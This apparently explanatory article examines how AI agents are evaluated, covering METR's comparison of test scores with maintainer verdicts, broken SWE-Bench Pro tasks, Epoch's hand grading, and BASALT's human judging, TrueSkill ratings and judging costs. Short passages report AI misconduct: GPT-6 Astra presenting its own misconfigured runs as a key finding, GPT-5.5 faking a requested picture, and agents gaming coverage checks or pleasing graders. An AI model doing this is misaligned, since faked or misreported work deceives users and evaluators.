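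METR is cautious about drawing conclusions about the models because each had a single attempt, while most of the human patches in the comparison had been revised after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026.

### Tests that reject good work

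Tests can also reject valid work. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected valid work. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The rate should be low on SWE-bench Verified, because people had screened its tasks to remove such tests.

SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public coding tasks, did much worse. Its makers designed the tasks to be longer and more realistic, and the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and five experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated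 the same tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. The true share may be higher, since the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict. They check for details that the instructions never mention, such as, hypothetically, the exact wording of an error message, so they fail code that does everything the agent was asked to do. According to OpenAI, this happens because contributors write tests to confirm that their own changes work and have no reason to allow for other solutions. Other broken tasks have instructions that omit a requirement or are misleading.

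The audit also found tests too lenient to catch incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least ten points came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Lenient tests could explain much of that. A model might also have inferred the unstated requirements or reproduced the original solution from its training data. The score was too high on some tasks and too low on others. These errors partly cancel in the total, so even a total that is about right would not reliably show which tasks a model can do.

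OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding design faults in SWE-bench Verified and signs that models had seen its tasks in training, but it has now withdrawn that recommendation. In these audits, people read the task, the tests and the reference solution to decide whether a test was wrong. Human judgement was therefore the ground truth for the tests, even in a field where automatic scoring works unusually well.

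### What more checks could catch

METR's studies are evidence about particular sets of tests, so they don't show that programs can't score software. Programmers already have tools that check some of what those tests miss. A linter finds formatting and style errors, and a coverage tool measures how much of the new code a set of tests runs. All four of the August patches that passed the hidden tests had inadequate tests of their own. A strict coverage check would plausibly have failed all four, making the automatic score as low as the human one.

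Some of the gap in the March study may be of this kind too. Projects normally run such tools on every patch before a maintainer looks at it, but METR could not keep them working on old versions of the code. So the maintainers may have rejected some patches for faults that the tools would have caught first.

Documentation and readability are harder to check automatically. A program can detect that a function has no description, but a person or another model has to read a description to judge whether it helps anyone. Agents can also game extra checks. An agent that has to reach 90% coverage can write tests that run every line and check none of the results. A wider set of checks would bring the score closer to the maintainers' verdicts, at least until developers trained agents on those checks.

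Training may already have widened the gap. METR pointed out in August 2025 that developers often train models on the results of automatic checks, so models might do better on whatever such checks can measure. If so, the test score should be rising faster than the merge rate. METR calls the March data weak evidence of this, which seems right. The corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

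### Tied on the index, apart by hand

Automatic scores can be too high for every model and still rank the models correctly. METR accepts that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, and someone choosing between two agents might not care about the 24 points. But the ranking can also be misleading. GPT-5 passed the tests on almost as many of the 95 issues as Claude 4.5 Sonnet (61 and 63), yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

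Hong (2026) more recently found a larger difference of this kind in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable's score as 174, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that Astra matched it. When Epoch graded the two models' work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

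Epoch had run an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the set-up, which had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each task allowed one attempt and came with about as much context as a new employee would get. The score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back all of that work if an employee submitted it.

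One of their examples shows an error that a person can catch. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and whether the write-up contained a finding would have passed this work.

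GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first in that round at 65% when graded by hand, and scored 169 and 166 on the index. By November, OpenAI's best model was about five points higher on the index but still at 65% by hand grading, while Anthropic's was eight points higher and had reached about 82%. Scores from different rounds are only loosely comparable because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. Mowshowitz's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will like and bad at working out what the user wanted. That would explain the pattern, but it is one commentator's reading of early reactions to the model.

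Epoch's result is weaker evidence about scoring than METR's, because the index is built from benchmarks that don't include the tasks Epoch graded by hand. Astra may just be worse at the kind of work in Epoch's tasks, in which case a perfect automatic score of those tasks might have shown the same 17 points. There are also only 11 tasks, so getting zero instead of 65% on one of them lowers a model's average by six points.

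### Beyond software

Outside software, large studies of AI agents' work tend to include human verdicts but no test scores. The best known covers freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. According to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025), a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

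An automatic check for complete, working files would have passed a lot of work that the judges rejected, much as the coding tests did. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the study, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below the quality a client would accept from a professional, which no simple program could detect. Another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short, source files missing or folders empty, and a simple program could catch much of that.

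The 2.5% figure is out of date. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, the study's other organiser, reports on newer models. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to produce a picture of a 3D model, and it faked the picture. This would have fooled a careless person as well as a program. A judge could notice only by opening the 3D project and inspecting the shapes inside.

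## How are human judgements turned into a ranking?

METR's maintainers and the judges of the freelance projects looked at one piece of work at a time and decided whether it was good enough. Each BASALT judge instead watched two agents attempt the same task and said which had done better. A program then turned thousands of these verdicts into a ranking.

### From a recorded attempt to a verdict

All the agents first attempt each task in the same set of worlds. Minecraft builds a world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same landscape and starting point. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues publish eleven test seeds for each task, which researchers should keep out of training. A program records a video of every attempt.

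Judges see the videos in pairs, and both videos in a pair come from the same world. Otherwise luck would decide many of the comparisons, since an agent that starts next to a cave has a much easier job than one that starts on an empty plain.

In 2022 the judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of 99%, and had to pass a short quiz about Minecraft. For MakeWaterfall, a judge first noted whether each player had created a waterfall and whether the video ended with a view of it. She then said which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. Finally, she gave the answer used for the ranking by choosing the better player overall or declaring a draw. She had to justify this answer in at least 100 characters.

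The written reasons helped the organisers catch careless judges. Milani and colleagues report in their retrospective that they threw out 417 answers for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text, and kept 3,049 from 65 workers. The reasons also show how people choose between two failures. One judge of MakeWaterfall compared two players who had both failed to finish the task. The judge complained that the player on the left could not climb a mountainside, and preferred the one on the right because "at least they seemed to know how to navigate".

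The 2022 field had 17 competitors, which makes 136 possible pairs. With eleven worlds and four tasks, that comes to nearly 6,000 different matches, about twice the number judged. So after each verdict, the software updated its ratings and picked the next pair to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. A match between two agents that look about equal, and whose ratings are still uncertain, provides far more information than one between a human expert and an agent that presses random keys, where the winner is obvious. This method probably raises the number of draws, since it favours close matches.

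Raw win counts are misleading when agents face opponents of different strengths. An agent that won 60% of its matches against strong opponents may well be better than one that won 80% against weak ones, so the organisers needed a rating method that takes the opponents into account.

### Comparisons, marks and separate questions

Milani and colleagues prefer pairwise comparisons to scores because most agents complete the BASALT tasks only partly, and partial work is hard to score consistently. If an agent levels a patch of ground, builds two walls of a house and leaves, it isn't obvious what mark out of ten it deserves, or how to make sure that the next judge would give a similar attempt the same mark. Comparisons also remove the effect of differences in strictness between judges. If one judge rarely gives more than 4 and another rarely gives less than 7, an agent's mark depends on who watched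 it, but the two judges may still prefer the same video.

Anyone who collects several independent marks for each agent can compute a standard error for the average, so Milani and colleagues are a little hard on marks when they say that they provide no estimate of uncertainty. Marks are also better than comparisons when somebody has to decide whether to use the work at all. A maintainer who learns that one patch beat another still doesn't know whether to merge it, and the winner of a BASALT match may have done no more of the task than walk up a hill. Judges in the GDMC settlement competition give scores in four categories, so an entrant at least learns whether they thought the settlement was any good.

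Separate questions about each criterion are most useful for finding out why an agent did badly. They revealed, for example, that GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as people but photographed them poorly. They can also show where two judges disagree. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents build playable video games, compared human marks with those of an automatic judge in a preliminary check. The overall marks were close, with the automatic judge slightly more generous. But people were stricter about the depth of the content and the artwork, while the automatic judge was stricter about whether the visuals worked.

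Turning criteria into a ranking requires weights, and nobody knows how much a good location should count relative to a good picture. BASALT's form leaves the weighing to the judge, whose overall verdict decides the match. The answers to the other questions serve as explanations and as a check on the judges. For that check, Milani and colleagues suggest looking at the random agent, which should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village.

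The ranking also depends on which question the judges answer. In 2021 the organisers gave a separate prize for the most human-like agent, using the same procedure except that judges compared how human the agents seemed. KAIROS won both prizes, but a clumsy agent that hesitates like a person could beat a fast, mechanical one on human-likeness and still lose to it on task performance.

### How TrueSkill rates an agent

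BASALT's ratings come from TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for its Xbox Live gaming service. Microsoft Research explains that TrueSkill represents each player's skill as a normal distribution (a bell curve) rather than a single fixed value. The mean μ is the best estimate of the player's skill, and the standard deviation σ is the uncertainty about it. A newcomer starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, so the method treats almost any skill between 8 and 42 as plausible.

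A good player sometimes plays badly, so performance in a match varies around skill. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the performance of player i as

$$p_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad s_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \beta^2)$$

Here s is an agent's skill, ε is random variation in its performance, and β sets how much that variation matters. The standard value of β is 4.17, half the initial standard deviation of the skill estimate. In BASALT, this variation includes both differences between an agent's runs and the arbitrary preferences of the people judging them.

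Player i wins if its performance is higher. The difference between two normally distributed performances is itself normally distributed, with a mean of μᵢ − μⱼ and a variance equal to the sum of all the variances involved. So the chance that i beats j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{c}\right), \qquad c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Two newcomers have equal means, which gives each of them a 50% chance.

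After the match, the winner's mean goes up and the loser's goes down:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\, v(t), \qquad \mu_j \leftarrow \mu_j - \frac{\sigma_j^2}{c}\, v(t), \qquad t = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{c}$$

The factor v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, measures surprise. It is small when the favourite wins and large when the outsider does. Both deviations shrink, because every result carries some information:

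$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\, w(t)\right], \qquad w(t) = v(t)\,\big(v(t) + t\big)$$

When two agents play their first game against each other, each has a variance σ² of 69.4. Since 2β² is 34.7, c is the square root of 173.6, or 13.18. Both means are 25, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. The winner's mean rises by 69.4/13.18 × 0.798 = 4.2 points to 29.2, and the loser's falls by the same amount to 20.8. Each variance falls by about a quarter to 51.8, which reduces each standard deviation to 7.2.

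The winner now has a 76% chance of winning a rematch. If it wins again, the ratings move by only 1.8 points. If it loses, they move by 5.7 points, which leaves the first winner at 23.5 and its opponent at 26.5.

Each agent has won once, yet the more recent winner is three points ahead. This happens because TrueSkill keeps a separate bell curve for each player and doesn't track how the errors in their ratings are linked, so the order of the matches affects the ratings. This would be a serious defect with only a handful of matches, but it matters much less after thousands, when each match has little influence. Shah and colleagues report that the deviation for a typical entry had fallen to about 0.7 by the end of the 2021 judging. At that point, a win between two equal agents moves their ratings by less than 0.1.

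TrueSkill counts a match as a draw if the two performances differ by less than some margin, so a win is slightly stronger evidence than it would be in a model without draws. In the documentation for a widely used Python version, the default draw probability is one in ten, and the same first match gives ratings of 29.4 and 20.6 instead of 29.2 and 20.8. A draw pulls the two ratings towards each other, but it has the same effect whether both agents built a good house or neither built anything.

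### TrueSkill and Elo

The older and better-known method is Elo, which comes from chess. Elo gives each player a single number R and no measure of uncertainty. Player A's expected chance of beating B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After a match, the winner takes points from the loser. The transfer is K(1 − E), where E is the winner's expected chance of winning and K is a constant, often 32. With K at 32, the winner takes 16 points from an equally rated player. Apart from its scale, this is the formula the BASALT organisers suggested for simulating a judge.

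Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, present their system as a generalisation of Elo and report that it is more accurate and settles faster. The reason is that it adjusts uncertain ratings more than established ones. Suppose a newcomer and an established agent both have a mean of 25, but the newcomer's deviation is 8.33 and the established agent's is 0.7. If the newcomer wins, TrueSkill raises its mean by 5.4 points and lowers its opponent's by 0.04. Elo would raise the newcomer and lower the established agent by the same 16 points, even if the win was lucky.

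BEDD also notes that TrueSkill can rate more than two competitors in one match, which Elo can't do. BASALT didn't use this feature, since its judges saw two videos at a time. The deviations were more useful to its organisers, who used them to choose which pair to show next and to decide when they had enough verdicts.

The choice of method may hardly matter if a researcher only wants the order. *GROOT* (2023), a paper on an agent that learns by watching videos of play, rated seven Minecraft players with both methods and got the same order. After 1,500 updates, the TrueSkill ratings were 34.2 for the human player, 29.1 for GROOT and 19.2 for the weakest agent, with deviations of about 1. With the standard β and no draws, these ratings imply that the human would beat GROOT in about 80% of matches and the weakest agent in about 99%.

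Both methods assume that a single number can describe how good an agent is, but one number can't always capture people's preferences. If agent A builds the prettiest house, B chooses the best spot and C does the least damage, a panel could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a majority. TrueSkill would then give the three agents about the same rating, as if the judges could hardly tell them apart, although they had clear preferences in every match. This is a reason to keep the criterion questions even though they don't affect the ranking.

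### One score from four tasks

BASALT computes a separate rating for each task, since an agent that is good at finding caves may be bad at building. To name a winner, the organisers had to combine four ratings into one. They originally planned, in the competition proposal by Shah and colleagues, to rescale the ratings within each task to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and then average them. This would prevent any task from dominating while still giving an agent more credit for winning a task by a wide margin than by a narrow one.

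The plan fails when all the agents behave alike. Their ratings on that task then differ by tiny amounts that are mostly noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns the noise into large differences. The organisers therefore put a floor under the divisor:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here x is an agent's TrueSkill mean on the task, while μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those means across all the entries, not the μ and σ of a single agent's bell curve. The formula rescales the entries if they are spread out by more than one TrueSkill point, but leaves small differences small if they are bunched more tightly.

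Shah and colleagues give these 2021 results for the four best entries and the organisers' imitation baseline. The results show what the formula rewards and what effect the floor has.

| Team | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
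| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its combined score on the other three tasks was slightly below average, while obsidian came first or second on all four. If the organisers had averaged the teams' places instead of their scores, obsidian would have won easily.

The floor mattered just as much. Without it, the scores on every task would have a standard deviation of 1. The eleven entries' scores have a standard deviation of 0.09 on the house task, 0.55 on the cave task and 0.75 on the pen task, so the formula must have divided by the floor on all three. Removing the floor would have multiplied the house scores by about eleven. Obsidian would then have won the competition with an average of about 1.3, and KAIROS would have come fourth with about 0.5.

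The organisers were right not to let that happen on the house task, where the best and worst entries were only 0.3 TrueSkill points apart. With the standard settings, that gap gives the best entry a 52% chance of beating the worst. But the floor of 1 was an arbitrary choice, and the judges had no say in it. A floor of 0.5 would still have kept the house scores small, but it would have put obsidian first and KAIROS, which won the prize, third.

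None of this shows that KAIROS's victory was undeserved. Someone who wants at least one task done well has good reason to prefer it, while someone who wants an all-rounder should choose obsidian. A single average hides this choice. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which evaluates language models on ten games, reports the same problem with its own combined Elo leaderboard. It adds a profile of each model's strengths in areas such as planning, spatial reasoning and reasoning about other players. For BASALT, the four task columns of the table already provide such a profile.

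### The results of 2021 and 2022

The top three teams of 2021 were too close to rank with confidence. Shah and colleagues write that a second round of judging could plausibly have ranked them differently, and a rough calculation supports this. If the rating on each task has an independent standard error of about 0.7, the average over four tasks has a standard error of 0.35, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.5. KAIROS was only 0.06 ahead of obsidian, so the chance that it was really better was about 55%. The gap of 0.5 between third and fourth place is more convincing, but it is only about one standard error.

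The judges also had trouble telling the agents apart in single matches. About 80% of the 2021 comparisons ended in a draw, according to the retrospective by Milani and colleagues.

Draws were much rarer in 2022. They made up 28% of the comparisons for FindCave, 31% for MakeWaterfall and 44% for each of the two building tasks. The organisers collected extra comparisons for the building tasks to compensate for their higher share of draws.

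Better agents may partly explain the difference. Contestants in 2022 could start from VPT, a model OpenAI had trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft, and their agents could all find their way around. Judges could then tell the agents apart by whether they placed blocks and acted coherently. But Milani and colleagues point out that the judges had also changed, from a small group of hired contractors to a much larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers, and that this may account for the difference.

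In 2022 the organisers also added two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, and matches against them are usually easy to judge. Because the two years differ in so many ways, the fall in draws is weak evidence about the agents.

The 2022 scores leave no doubt about the distance between people and machines.

| Player | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
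|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp won with an agent that used scripts, including one that built a house wall by wall. UniTeam came second with an agent that searched recordings of human players for a similar situation and copied what the human had done. GoUp beat every other team on three of the tasks but didn't come close to either human on any of them. The random agent came last on every task, which suggests that the judges were paying attention.

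### Why the scores mean nothing outside the group

A score gives an agent's distance from the average of the group it competed in, and the groups were different in the two years, so scores can't be compared between the two tables. The drop in KAIROS's score from 0.67 to −0.36 doesn't show that it got worse. Its 2021 waterfall score of 2.81 is higher than either human's score in 2022, but that doesn't show that it was better than the humans. KAIROS also entered a completely different agent the second time.

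Suppose four agents have ratings of 22, 24, 26 and 28. The average is 25, so the best agent is 3 points above it. If two human players with ratings of 37 are added, the average rises to 29, and the same agent is 1 point below it even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The floor and the standard deviation complicate the arithmetic, but an agent's score still depends on who else is rated.

The underlying TrueSkill ratings are relative too. Adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change any predicted result, because the formula uses only the difference between two means. A group of terrible agents and a group of excellent ones can therefore have identical ratings. Shah and colleagues accept this and say that scores from different years of the competition can't easily be compared.

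The obvious remedy is to keep the opponents the same, which BEDD makes possible by providing all 3,049 comparisons from 2022 and the videos that the judges watched. The comparisons cover 17 competitors: the best 13 teams, the imitation baseline, the random agent and two humans, who also co-wrote the BEDD paper. A researcher with a new agent runs it on the published seeds and hires judges to compare its videos with the stored ones. The old comparisons fix the ratings of the old agents, so she pays only for matches that involve the new one. Among other conditions, Milani and colleagues require that the agent see only the pixels on the screen, that nobody modify the game, and that the final judges be people.

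This solves most of the problem, because two agents that enter in different years now face the same opponents, and the random agent and the humans give the scale a recognisable bottom and top. But the researcher has to keep using the original group's average and standard deviation, or each new entry will shift everyone's score again.

But the new judges may have different habits from those of 2022. If they call more draws, the new agent's rating will move closer to its opponents' ratings for reasons unrelated to its performance. The dataset also has few strong opponents. If an agent always beats GoUp, only matches against the two humans can show how much better than GoUp it is. This was a minor problem in 2023, when no agent was near the human level, but it becomes serious as agents improve.

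### Who judges the agents of 2025 and 2026?

More recent work on Minecraft agents has mostly relied on success rates. *OpenHA* (2025) tests its agents on more than 800 tasks, such as fighting hostile creatures, that people designed and checked. Each agent attempts every task at least three times, in a different world each time, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed. *MineStudio* (2024), a software package for developing such agents, automatically evaluates videos of their play, including videos of building. In *MineExplorer* (2026), a language model helped select the tasks by removing those that depend on special knowledge of Minecraft, which left 1,497 out of 3,382.

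The BASALT tasks are still in use. In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues tested their agent Mirror and several older agents on the eleven worlds of the 2022 competition, but replaced the human judges with fixed criteria. In FindCave, for example, an attempt succeeds if the agent enters a cave or a ravine.

| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
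| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A second version of Mirror, which also learned from recordings of players' key presses, reached 91% on FindCave and 45% on MakeWaterfall. So the best agents now find caves nearly as often as people do, which none did in 2022. No agent that learns its behaviour has built a pen or a house; only GoUp's scripted agent does. With eleven worlds, each success is worth nine percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. An agent that succeeds in 4 of the 11 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%.

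The fixed criteria rank GoUp, UniTeam and KAIROS in the same order as the 2022 human judges did on every task, apart from ties, but the gaps differ in size. On the house task, GoUp's success rate is close to the human one, at 91% against 100%, but the judges gave its houses 1.11 and the humans' houses about 2.3. The criteria also can't distinguish between agents that fail. UniTeam and KAIROS both get 0% for their houses, although the judges preferred UniTeam's attempts.

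Success rates have one advantage over the BASALT scores: they mean the same thing whichever agents take part. If another agent reaches 60% on MakeWaterfall under the same rule, it does better than Mirror by that rule. But success rates don't show whose waterfalls people would rather look at. Mirror and GoUp are level at 36%, and Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as similar to those that humans make. They could test that claim by showing human judges the videos stored in BEDD, which would take a few hundred new comparisons.

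## What does human evaluation cost?

A few hundred new comparisons of Minecraft videos would cost less than $2,000 at the price BASALT's organisers paid in 2022. That is cheap for a single check of one agent. The cost rises quickly when two agents are closely matched, and rises further when only an expert can judge the work.

### BASALT's accounts

In their proposal for the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues estimated that human evaluation would cost about $100 per submission. They thought this was too expensive to repeat throughout the contest, so they planned to pay judges only once, at the end.

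The next year's judging cost much more. Milani and colleagues spent $14,849 and got 3,049 usable comparisons, or $4.87 per comparison and about $870 for each of the 17 competitors. The total was slightly more than the $14,000 in prizes for the three best teams, and more than the $10,000 the organisers had set aside to pay people for recording demonstrations.

The BASALT organisers paid more than they meant to. They offered $3.75 per answer, expecting each to take 15 minutes, which would have been $15 an hour. Workers needed only 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned about $44 an hour. At the intended rate, an answer would have cost $1.28. A later researcher could plausibly pay less than BASALT did, although lower pay might attract fewer careful workers. The usable answers account for about $11,400 of the total. The rest included bonuses for workers who helped find faults in the form, and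 presumably also marketplace fees and some answers the organisers later threw out.

Judges spent about 274 hours on the usable comparisons. A typical waterfall comparison took about five minutes, and a typical house comparison took just over six. Unless most house attempts ended well before the 12-minute limit, many judges can't have watched both videos in full at normal speed, so the low price may partly reflect how little time they spent on each comparison.

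Screening the judges also took work. One of the organisers wrote the Minecraft quiz, which had eight questions on topics such as which creatures can hurt a player and what a bed is for. Workers passed if they got at least 65% of the checkboxes right, including those they correctly left blank. Random guessing gets half of them right on average, so the quiz probably kept out few people other than those who had never played.

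The organisers still had to discard 417 answers, 12% of the total. To find them, they had to read the written reasons, which total 114,000 words in the usable answers alone. The $14,849 doesn't include the organisers' own time.

### Close agents need more comparisons

Suppose agent A's true win rate against agent B is 70%, not counting draws. A researcher who doesn't know this has to collect enough verdicts to rule out luck. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, handles this kind of problem by approximating the number of wins with a bell curve.

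If the agents were equally good, A's share of n decisive comparisons would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5/√n. At 95% confidence, the researcher concludes that the agents differ only if the share is at least 1.96 standard errors away from 0.5. She also wants a good chance of passing that threshold when A really is better. For an 80% chance, known as 80% power, A's true win rate p has to lie 0.84 of its own standard errors beyond the threshold:

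$$p - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.5 + 1.96\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Solving for n gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a win rate of 70%, n is 47. For 55% it is about 780, because halving A's lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A simpler approximation by Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives 49 and 785.

Draws raise the cost further because they don't show which agent is better. In 2022, 37% of BASALT's comparisons were draws, which brought the price of a decisive comparison to $7.76. In 2021, 80% were draws, and at that rate a researcher needs five comparisons on average to get a decisive one.

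| A's true win rate | Decisive comparisons needed | Cost with no draws | Cost with 37% draws | Cost with 80% draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | $230 | $360 | $1,100 |
| 60% | 194 | $940 | $1,500 | $4,700 |
| 55% | 780 | $3,800 | $6,100 | $19,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $24,000 | $38,000 | $119,000 |

The best house-builder of 2021 had about a 52% chance of beating the worst. Telling those two apart by direct comparison would have taken a larger number of decisive verdicts than the whole 2022 round produced. Draws also tend to be more common when competitors are closely matched, as Lee found when people compared chatbots.

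These sums cover one pair of agents on one task. BASALT collected fewer verdicts per pair than this, with any two competitors meeting fewer than six times per task on average. TrueSkill can still compare them because it also uses their results against shared opponents, and each competitor played about 90 matches per task.

Hiring more judges helps only up to a point, because the formula assumes every comparison is independent, and verdicts on the same world are not. If an agent got lucky in one of BASALT's eleven worlds, every judge who watches that video will tend to favour that agent. Suppose verdicts on the same world have a correlation of 0.1. Then even an unlimited number of verdicts on eleven worlds carries no more information than 110 independent ones (11 divided by 0.1), far short of 780. The researcher would have to record the agents in more worlds, which takes computer time but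 no extra judging.

Lee found almost no such effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions, because visitors rarely submit the same question. Most comparisons there were also easy. Lee examined 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive verdicts each. In the median pair, the better chatbot won 82% of the time, and 26 verdicts would have been enough to show this even at 90% power. In six pairs, the win rate was within ten percentage points of 50%, and a typical pair among these needed about 500 verdicts. The sample makes comparisons look somewhat easier than they are, since pairs with a clear difference tended to receive more verdicts.

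The most expensive rows of the table are probably not worth paying for. If 80% of comparisons are draws and A wins 55% of the rest, judges prefer A in 11% of all comparisons and B in 9%. Establishing that difference costs $19,000, and most users would never notice it. Lee is right that a study which finds no difference has often collected too few verdicts, but the researcher can still report how large a difference she could have missed, which is often all anyone needs to know.

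### Waiting for a verdict

In 2021 the organisers allowed two weeks for judging, from the submission deadline on 15 October to 29 October, and planned to announce the winners on 12 November, a month before the conference. Shah and colleagues report that the organisers announced them only about a week before the workshop, even though they had received fewer submissions than expected and none of the top teams needed live human feedback when the organisers retrained their agents. They advise future organisers to allow at least three months.

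The 2022 judging ran from November to January. The 274 hours come to just over four for each of the 65 judges, so watching videos can't account for most of that period. Recruiting people, fixing the form and vetting the answers presumably took much of it.

Contestants can wait weeks for results at the end of a contest, but not each time they need to know whether a change has improved their agent. Human evaluation would be expensive even if the judges were instant. Testing twenty changes on one task, with enough judging to detect any that would beat the previous version 60% of the time, would cost about $30,000 if draws were as common as in 2022. In practice, contestants had to rely largely on their own impressions.

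The lack of feedback may have discouraged people from taking part. In 2021, BASALT received 271 submissions from about 300 registered participants, or 0.9 each, while its sister contest, MineRL Diamond, received 1,190 from about 450, or 2.6 each. MineRL Diamond has a reward function, so its contestants could see at once whether a change had raised their score. Shah and colleagues suspect that this difference in feedback contributed to the gap. They also blame a submission system that was hard to use and tasks that were hard to make progress on, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

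The 2022 competition added an introductory task, crafting a diamond shovel, which had a reward function and could be scored automatically. Submissions rose to 504, and Milani and colleagues believe the new task was part of the reason. But the number of teams that beat the organisers' baselines only rose from 10 to 11.

### Attempts to save money

In 2021 the organisers hoped that volunteers would provide feedback during the contest. Teams had to compare other teams' agents each time they resubmitted, which should have taken an hour or two for all four tasks. The organisers also invited Minecraft players to help and gave out five prizes by lottery to those who did.

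The public leaderboard was built from too few comparisons. Its order was completely different from the final leaderboard's, so it was a poor guide for the teams that followed it. Shah and colleagues recommend that future organisers either make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it.

The organisers had planned to use the volunteers' ranking to select finalists if paying to judge every entry proved too expensive. Only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and the organisers judged all ten. With a larger field, they might have eliminated the eventual winner before any paid judge had seen its videos. Judging only finalists can save a lot of money, but the selection needs to be reliable enough to keep the good entries in.

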